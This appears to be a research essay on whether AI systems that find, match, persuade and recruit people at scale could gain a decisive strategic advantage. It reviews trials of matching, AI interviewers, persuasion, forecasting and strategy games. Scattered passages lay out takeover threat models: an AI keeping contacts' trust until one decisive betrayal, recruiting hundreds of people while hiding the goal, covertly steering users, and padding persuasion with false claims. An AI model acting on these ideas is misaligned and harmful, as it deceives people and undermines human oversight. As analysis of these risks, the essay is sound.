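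Trust is harder to obtain on a large scale. People have a reason to believe a message from a friend, and a friend who makes a bad introduction risks losing the friendship. An AI could build a record of good introductions with each person, and might earn more trust than most acquaintances have. But people confide in someone partly because they expect discretion. If the boat-builder learns that the trick has reached a competitor, the AI will hear fewer tricks, and so will similar systems if the story spreads.

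The conquistadors could succeed despite betraying people, because seizing an emperor has to work only once. A search that depends on a steady supply of private information requires keeping the sources' trust for years. But an AI planning a single decisive move could keep that trust until it acted and then betray its contacts, who might have no earlier betrayal to warn them.

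## AI systems that find, match and persuade people

### Who has the conversations

An AI system can carry news between two strangers, as a human broker does, only if it is in touch with both. The largest assistants now reach a substantial part of humanity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026), after gaining 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

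The true number of people using ChatGPT is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that a 2025 study of ChatGPT counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice.

Even 1.2 billion separate people would be only about 15% of the world's population. A random 15% of humanity would include both the chemist with the peeling coating and the boat-builder only about 2% of the time. The odds are better if people with useful knowledge are keener users, and they may be. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that educated people in highly paid professions were more likely to use it for work. If half of all people with useful knowledge used the same assistant, its users would include both the chemist and the boat-builder 25% of the time. But both must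 also have mentioned the relevant fact to the assistant. If each had only a one in ten chance of having done so, the figure would fall to 0.25%.

Most conversations are requests for help. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at about 29% of use, and seeking information and writing at 24% each. An assistant therefore receives much more information about what people want than about what they know. The chemist will ask why the coating peels, but the boat-builder whose method works has no reason to describe it. Writing requests may be the best source of what people know, because people often ask for help editing drafts, which can contain things they would never think to explain.

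### What one conversation contains and what a company could learn

The model that talks to the chemist has no access to what the boat-builder told another copy of it an hour earlier. It can use its training, the chemist's messages, anything it looks up, and perhaps notes from the chemist's earlier chats. The boat-builder's conversation is stored on the company's servers, but the chemist's model can't use it unless the company builds a system that connects the two. Training a later model on both conversations might help a little, but a remark that one person made once may have almost no effect on the model, and the model could not identify whom to contact.

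Companies can already analyse conversations in bulk. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations, in which a model sorted messages by topic and purpose to produce statistics about users in general. But matching people requires rare details and the identity of the person who supplied them, which a privacy-preserving analysis is meant to leave out.

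A company could afford to do this. If extracting the wants and offers from each message cost a hundredth of a cent, processing 2.5 billion messages a day would cost $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year.

Privacy rules are a more serious obstacle. Consumer terms generally let a provider keep conversations and, unless the user objects, train models on them. Contracts with businesses are usually stricter, and businesses hold many of the most valuable unpublished facts. Passing one user's technique to another is a different use, and European law limits companies' reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. A company could ask its users for permission. It could also search the stored conversations for its own benefit and keep what it found to itself, which would be harder for outsiders to detect.

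### Background networking

The most detailed proposal for matching people with AI is Forethought's sketch of "background networking". It assumes that people have agreed to take part, and works like this:

1. **Profiles.** Each person gives an AI helper access to things like social media posts, emails and chatbot history. The helper turns them into a private profile of what the person wants and can offer, and may ask questions where it is unsure. People can also state their wishes directly.
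2. **A registry.** A searchable store holds everybody's wants and offers, while keeping most of the details private.
3. **Searches.** Each person's helper looks through the registry for possible matches. It sees only enough about the other person to decide whether the match is worth exploring.
4. **Notices.** When a match looks especially promising, the system notifies the people involved. It might also take the first steps for them, such as exploring what a deal would look like.

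A helper that had read a few of the boat-builder's emails could list the trick as an offer, even if the builder didn't know it was valuable. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) calls the same idea a "magic network" and says it might connect people before they know to look.

Forethought thinks existing AI systems are good enough to start building this, though a large version would need a proper index. It expects people to pay for introductions as they pay brokerage fees. The service would be of little use with few members, so Forethought suggests starting with a single community or with an existing matchmaker, such as a recruiter.

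Comparing every possible pair of people would be too expensive. A billion people make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so if a model could assess a pair for a hundredth of a cent, assessing all of them would cost $50 trillion. An index avoids this by grouping similar wants and offers, so that a helper can go straight to the most likely matches. If the index produced a shortlist of 100 for each person, the model would have to assess only 100 billion pairs, which would cost $10 million.

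But the index would have skipped all but one in five million pairs, and it would tend to skip the ones where the want and the offer look least alike. A system could miss fewer of these by first using a model to list the kinds of knowledge that might solve the chemist's problem, and then searching for each kind. This would find the boat-builder, but it would work less well for a connection that neither people nor the model could describe in advance.

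People might also lie to the registry, exaggerating what they can offer to get more introductions. Forethought notes a similar problem with AI mediators, which people can sometimes benefit from misleading. So each match needs checking, just as a proposed link between two papers does.

Forethought's worry about surveillance is hard to resolve, because criminals could use the system to find each other if the profiles were completely private. Forethought says it does not know how best to handle this. It also warns that confidential coordination tools in general could help companies fix prices or help a small group plot a coup.

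A coup is the case most relevant to a decisive strategic advantage. A plotter normally risks being reported each time they sound out a possible ally. A private matching service could identify people who wanted the same thing before any of them had told another person. The same service could help opponents of a coup find each other, and Forethought expects the benefits of coordination to outweigh the harms if the tools are designed carefully. Whether they do depends on who controls the service's registry, because a company that ran it could give its own searches full access and restrict everyone else's.

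### Trials of matching

The best trial of AI matching so far assigned refugees to Swiss cantons, or regions. Switzerland distributes refugees among the cantons by quota, and placement officers often have little information about where each person would do well. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested a program that predicted where each refugee would be most likely to find work. The program is a statistical model trained on past placements and does not talk to anyone.

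Between 2020 and 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly assigned about 2,000 cases, each a person or family, to receive either the program's recommendation or one drawn at random within the same quotas. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had received. Over the first three years, adults in the randomly placed cases had a job in 22.3% of months, and the program raised this by 2.2 percentage points. By the end of the third year, 47.7% of the randomly placed cases had at least one adult in work, and the program raised this by 5.2 points. Bansak and colleagues compare the gain to that from hundreds of hours of intensive language training, at a far lower cost.

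The program achieved this with poor data. The register it used left out education, occupation, work experience and language skills, all of which an assistant would know after talking to each refugee for an hour. On the other hand, the program had only 26 cantons to choose from, and it improved employment by about a tenth.

The benefits also took a long time to appear, with almost no difference between the groups after six months. A system that introduces people to each other may also have to wait a long time for results, and it can't improve its matches until it learns which ones worked. The program had no detectable effect for refugees who arrived in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had made its training data a poor guide, though this comparison was not planned in advance. A matching system might fail in a similar way when its owner needs it most, such as during a war or a coup.

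The Swiss authority also had the power to send people where the program suggested. Officers made the final decision, but recommending a canton raised the chance that they sent a case there by 88 percentage points. Even a small fraction of that effect would be a good result for a system that can only make suggestions to strangers.

No comparable trial seems to exist for introductions between people. *Personality-Enhanced Social Recommendations in SAMI* (2025) comes from a project that introduces online students to each other, but it tests only whether models can infer personality from students' introductory posts. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) matches 50 simulated men with 50 simulated women. The remaining evidence comes from the LinkedIn experiments.

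### Trials of AI interviewers

AI systems have done well at getting useful information out of people in conversation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel ran an experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed real job applicants. The experiment covered 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the main comparison covered 53,660 applications. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

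Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The higher retention suggests that the extra people hired were not simply better at doing well in AI interviews.

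The AI interviews also had problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of them and that applicants found the AI less natural. The AI could hold any number of conversations at once, but recruiters still had to review the results, which took them about twice as long as reviewing interviews conducted by people.

Nearly four in five of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because it was more convenient. This suggests that an AI might find millions of people willing to talk to it, but job applicants already want to tell an interviewer what they can do. The boat-builder gains nothing by answering questions about surface preparation, and a general who might join a coup has good reasons not to answer.

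### Persuasion in a single conversation

After finding the right person, a system may have to change their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

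The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement, relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
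|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human was from.

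The AI systems seem to have beaten the debaters mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a persuader might gain from adding weak or false ones.

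If volume is the main advantage, that advantage should shrink in meetings and phone calls, where nobody can take in 294 words at once. Powerful people make many of their important decisions in those settings. They also have staff who can check 37 claims, though the staff may use an AI to do it.

In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get donations for the charity. People could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. That is a large difference in skill, but because people risked at most £1, the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to leave a job or break the law.

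Most of the effect later wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading matters little if the persuader needs only a single vote or signature, but a persuader who needs people's cooperation for years would have to keep persuading them or pay them.

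### Persuasion in everyday use

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation, which might never happen in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. The researchers built an assistant with features like ChatGPT's and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they secretly changed its instructions for some of them. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each of those users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.

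This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

The hidden campaign failed mostly because it had too few openings to mention basic income. The researchers had chosen a topic that is easy to connect to work, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested financial topics on the home screen. By the end, 40% had still never seen a mention. Weekly surveys showed no clear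 sign that the effect was building up.

Raising a subject at every opportunity doesn't work, because people notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and journalists quickly reported it.

A very small average effect could still decide a close vote. If a provider moved 1% of voters from one side to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points. The experiment was too imprecise to show whether a provider would have this effect, because its estimate ranges from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7 once the margin of error is included. A provider would also have to keep the instruction secret from its own employees and from every researcher who tests its models.

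These results suggest that an assistant would have trouble changing people's views on subjects they haven't asked about, but broad search mostly does not require that. The chemist has asked for help with the coating, so an assistant can openly recommend the boat-builder's trick and give 37 reasons to try it. Such opportunities arise constantly, because requests for practical guidance are the largest category of ChatGPT use.

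Shopping is a good test of persuasion because the customer has asked for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose sponsored products about 27% of the time when a chatbot only listed them first, and 55.5% of the time when it argued for them, even though the experimenters had told people that it would promote some products and had labelled those products as sponsored. When the experimenters instructed the chatbot to hide its intentions, the figure fell to 40.7%. Here too, open persuasion worked better than hidden persuasion, and a warning did little to protect people.

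This makes an adviser that people choose to consult, like the corporate adviser in Sotala's scenario, more worrying than a secret propagandist. But people may be slow to trust such an adviser. In the study by Velez and colleagues, participants had four weeks to get used to the assistant, and their average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

### Agents that get people to do things

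Outside of experiments, AI agents have so far enlisted people only on a small scale. In AI Village, a public project run by the non-profit Sage, several agents with their own computers and a shared chat raised about $2,000 for charity in spring 2025. Their next task was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They arranged an evening event in a San Francisco park with help from a human volunteer, and 23 people came.

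Some of those people probably gave money or turned up because it was amusing to have an AI ask, and that novelty will wear off. The agents ran on models that are now far behind the best, and they wasted a lot of time on basic tasks such as sharing documents. Current models would surely organise the event more competently, but it is less clear that many more people would come.

An AI agent with money can hire people instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands that must be done in person, such as collecting a parcel or attending a meeting. In its first weeks, far more people offered to work than there were tasks, so willing workers may be easy to find, at least for short jobs that anyone could do. Such a service could close some of the gap between an AI acting alone and a state with its own laboratories. For example,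 the AI could pay someone to post a sample of the chemist's coating to a testing firm, but running a laboratory takes skilled people who turn up every day.

### Many people over a long time

No published study appears to have tested an AI system that chooses people, recruits them and coordinates their work towards a distant goal. Trials of parts of this process show that an AI can interview well and win an argument, and that a statistical model can improve placements when a government carries them out. These parts might work less well together. For instance, the people a search identifies as most useful may be the hardest to persuade because they know the subject. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less).

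Coordination is also largely untested at this scale. In another of Forethought's sketches, an AI helps a group of 3 to 300 people who want to reach an agreement. It interviews each member in private, maps out where they disagree, and proposes next steps until everyone can accept the plan. For high-stakes negotiations between AI representatives, Forethought says the necessary security does not exist yet, and nobody knows how to make sure that a representative serves a person's deeper interests instead of just pleasing them.

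Secrecy becomes harder as the group grows. If each person the AI approaches has a 1% chance of alerting somebody, then after it approaches 300 people there is only a 5% chance that none of them has. The risk is lower if each person sees only an ordinary-looking job, because they then have little to report. But people who don't know the purpose of their work can't use their judgement to further it, so the AI would have to foresee more of the problems itself.

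Introductions would be the easiest part to test. Researchers could introduce some scientists to partners chosen by an AI and others to partners chosen at random from related fields, then count the joint projects two years later. If 1% of the random introductions led to a project and 2% of the AI's did, they would need about 2,300 introductions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be a big undertaking for a university, but a company with a billion users could make that many introductions in a day, as LinkedIn did with its own tests, and would not have to publish what it learned.

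## Whether better information makes for better strategy

An AI system that has made a useful discovery or found the right person to recruit still has to decide what to do next. A company can learn a rival's plans and respond badly, and armies with good intelligence have lost wars. The size of the lead from broad search therefore depends on how much knowing more improves the system's decisions.

### The case that strategy is what counts

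In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the LessWrong writer benwr argues that people worried about AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents. These would be better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Among people, the skill belongs to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. According to benwr, it includes at least these abilities:

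- predicting the world, and especially what people and groups will do
- persuading, manipulating, delegating and building coalitions
- making plans and gathering resources over years, and changing the plans as conditions change

An agent with these abilities could do without many others. If it couldn't solve a Rubik's cube, it could pay or persuade someone else to do it. benwr expects no existential risk from AI agents until they reach human level at strategy, but thinks the risk is likely to follow soon after.

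Broad search would help most with prediction, because an archive of conversations would show what voters, officials and soldiers were thinking before any poll did. It would also help an agent choose whom to approach. It would help less with a five-year plan, which depends on many things that nobody has thought or said yet.

Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, commented that he expected agents with good strategic reasoning to have only a limited advantage at first, especially because people would be using many other AI tools. He imagined an agent on his laptop with bad goals and little money, and assumed that humanity would survive it. benwr answered that the definition covers what an agent can do in its actual situation, so to meet it the laptop agent would need resources that rival those of the most capable human groups. Gooen still doubted that even those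 groups are very powerful without a lot of money, though he agreed that such an AI with $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

benwr's answer makes the claim safer but less informative. An agent with both the skill and the means to outdo the best human groups is dangerous almost by definition, and what remains unclear is how far the skill would help it to get the means. Gooen has guessed that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective each year. Over ten years that compounds to 63%, which would delight shareholders but come nowhere near world domination. He has no data behind the guess, however.

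Another commenter suggested that people could stay ahead by improving their own tools. benwr thought this was possible in principle but expected that AI agents could use most of the same tools.

### Knowledge that a central planner lacks

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) made the best-known argument that central decision-makers can't know enough. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle this week, and that everybody has a little of it. A planning office gets only statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality in ways that may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that people on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

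Hayek also wrote that this kind of knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu inferred that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with it. That seems too strong for a system that talks to people, because such a system doesn't need statistics. It can ask a factory manager which machines are idle and read the answer in the manager's own words. A manager with 50 such facts to update each week, at 30 seconds each, would spend 25 minutes reporting them.

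Hayek's argument is stronger where people have reasons not to answer honestly. A manager who fears losing a machine will say it is busy, and people have more reason to lie to a more powerful questioner. A system with many sources could compare their accounts, but only when several people know the same fact.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation in two ways. It can write down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it lets a headquarters process far more information. Their model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find that the early evidence mostly fits. They also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power, although some conditions still favour decentralisation. This supports the idea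 that better information shifts power towards the centre, but a firm can grow much larger than its competitors without being able to dominate a country.

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. The boat-builder may judge by touch when a surface is ready, and no interviewer could learn that skill by questioning him. A system could recover some of it by watching him work and measuring the results. It could also hire him, as with the Rubik's cube, and then it would only need to know that he has the skill. Tacit knowledge therefore does little to stop a system from finding the right person, but it makes doing without people harder. An AI that relies on skilled workers has to keep them willing to work and, if the project is secret, keep them from revealing it.

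### Systems that no amount of data makes predictable

Even complete and honest information about the present would not always reveal the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues this using chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, predict well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

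Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead the path of a pinball can be predicted. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. Someone who could locate the ball to the nearest millimetre could predict about two bounces. Measuring its position ten million times as precisely would let them predict only ten more.

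Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a particular person precisely over a long period. This would undermine stories like the one in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), in which an AI in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, and this sets off a chain of events that no human could have followed.

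*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same argument would rule out successful planning by people, who often succeed in a chaotic world. Ruling out a takeover would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. An AI could also make some chaotic systems predictable by acting on them. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience* added that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

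These replies are convincing where a strategist can act again after each surprise. A pinball player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time. Cortés adjusted his plans in this way in Mexico. Broad search suits this approach because a system in touch with millions of people would get early news of changes.

Large numbers can also make prediction easier. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when individual events are not. An AI system recruiting engineers doesn't need to know which of 1,000 will accept an offer if it can predict that about 50 will. Chaos is a much greater obstacle to plans that depend on a single event, such as a coup that needs the support of one particular general or an attack on a nuclear-armed state's missiles, which allows no second attempt.

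### Long plans and short tasks

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields but doubt that it will have much of an advantage in strategy. They say the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI tools for short-term tasks. People can judge the result of a short-term task, such as a bridge design, on its own merits, but they can't judge a ten-year plan for a company with confidence until the company has tried it.

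They think the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to improve long-term plans much. So they expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one who has AI engineers and advisers.

Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from Swedish men's cognitive test scores in army entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of large companies and 0.7 for members of parliament. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

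However, in the same data, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at those with 250 or more. That suggests ability matters more as the job grows. The executives also all have about the same amount of time to read and talk. No Swedish executive has read every customer's complaint and spoken with every employee each week, so the data provide almost no evidence about the value of breadth.

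Barak and Edelman also point out that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts reach the end, but only about one in 23,000 attempts with 1,000 steps do. This makes it hard to train an AI on whole wars or careers. A system could still learn the short tasks within a plan and leave the planning to someone else.

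They are more dismissive of social manipulation, comparing it to persuading a dog to give up a bone. The experiments in which AI systems out-argued elite debaters count against that view, at least for short conversations.

Their essay is a better argument against an AI taking over by itself than against a company or state taking over with AI. If most of AI's power lies in short tasks, a company or state with much better tools for those tasks could win with ordinary plans. Broad search consists largely of such tasks, since each proposed connection can be judged separately. The essay's argument also depends on defenders having comparable tools, which they might lack if the leading company or state kept its best models and its archive to itself.

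### Forecasts compared with experts'

Forecasting tournaments test the ability to predict, and AI systems have improved quickly at them. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional human forecasters. The table gives the bot team's average score per question, taken from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the humans did better.

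| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to show that either side is better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten, so adding more bots didn't help without a way to tell which ones to trust.

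Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranks above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in April superforecasters still led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

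Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results come from current forecasters and also suggest rough parity, so that conclusion seems right.

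The comparison with market prices matters more for broad search. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. This is good evidence for Hayek's view that prices combine what many people know. But the traders can read the same public sources as the AI forecasters. A system with a private archive might know things that the price doesn't reflect, and no published test seems to have included one.

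AI could give a strategist many more forecasts, even if it were no better than experts at making them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A government that would once have asked experts about three options could get forecasts for 300. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks tacit judgement matters less than he once thought, because a model can replace much of it with detailed analysis of past cases.

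He also warns that knowing the probability of a single outcome is rarely enough to decide what to do. Decision-makers need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change that. Several companies have systems of about the same quality, so a forecasting bot alone would not put its owner ahead.

### Strategy games

Games test whether a model can turn information into a winning plan. In *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), seven models played 307 eight-player games of *Civilization V*, in which each player develops a civilisation over hundreds of turns. The models chose goals, technologies, policies and general priorities, while the game's own AI moved the units.

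The best setup, using Kimi-K2.5, was rated 1503, compared with 1500 for the game's rule-based strategist. A player with most of its strategy switched off, choosing technologies and policies at random, was rated 1339. On the usual rating scale, the rule-based strategist would do better than this nearly random player about 72% of the time. Strategy clearly mattered, but good tactics kept a player with almost no strategy fairly competitive.

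Chen and colleagues also varied how the strategist received information. In some games, a weaker model summarised the same data into briefings on the military, the economy and diplomacy. This raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen-3.5's by 75, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 99. With briefings, the share of time Sonnet spent pursuing a scientific victory rose from 65% to 78%, so they apparently made it stick more closely to a plan that wasn't working well. In many games, two copies of Sonnet also pursued the same victory and reduced each other's chances. The same could happen to real rivals who take advice from the same model.

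Most models changed their goal only two to six times per game, usually when they were already losing, while the rule-based strategist changed its goal about 20 times. The models did poorly at adjusting their plans as conditions changed. But all of them are now well behind the best models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a gap between planning and execution using a benchmark called STAR. Two models command equal armies on a small map where each sees only part of the enemy's forces. In one version they can think for as long as they like, and in the other the battle continues while they think. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they act.

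| Model | Wins with unlimited time | Wins in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81% | 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B, quick version | 23% | 73% |

The two versions faced somewhat different opponents, but the reversal is probably too large for that to explain it. Li and colleagues conclude that planning and execution are distinct abilities. Slowness may explain much of the gap, since the quick version of Qwen3-30B took 492 actions per game and the thinking version took 95. GLM-4.6, which ran on very fast infrastructure, did well both ways. A rich leader could buy faster hardware, and a negotiation that lasts for weeks gives even a slow model plenty of time. The gap matters more in hacking or drone combat, where seconds count.

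### From games to politics and war

In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines states letting AI models guide their competition with one another. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in a series of scenarios. The results suggested a future in which AI agents make dozens of moves a day, looking for any advantage, and even models that understand the risk of escalation drift towards conflict. Leaders might be afraid to intervene because events are moving too fast for them. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a small number of scenarios. If he is right, equally good strategists on both sides could cause a catastrophe without giving either side a decisive advantage.

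Forecasting questions are a limited substitute for this kind of contest. Somebody else chooses the question, most answers arrive within months, and the forecast rarely changes the outcome. A strategist has to work out which questions matter, and its opponents will react to what it does. Games include opponents who react, but everybody knows the rules and what counts as winning. Chen and colleagues warn against treating their results as a measure of real-world competence and advise against using similar systems for real decisions.

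The tests may also understate what broad search could do, because the bots had no private archive and the game players could not talk to insiders, such as a general's unhappy deputy. A fairer test would give a system both a private archive and access to insiders, in a realistic exercise against experts with good AI tools of their own.

Wars also give a strategist fewer rounds to play than games do. A strategist with a 55% chance of winning each round would win most of 101 equal and independent rounds about 84% of the time, and most of 1,001 rounds about 99.9% of the time. A modest edge could therefore become overwhelming in trading, recruiting or lobbying, where success comes from many small moves, unless the losing side changes the contest by escalating. But an attempt to disarm a nuclear power is a single round, and few leaders would accept a 45% chance of losing it.
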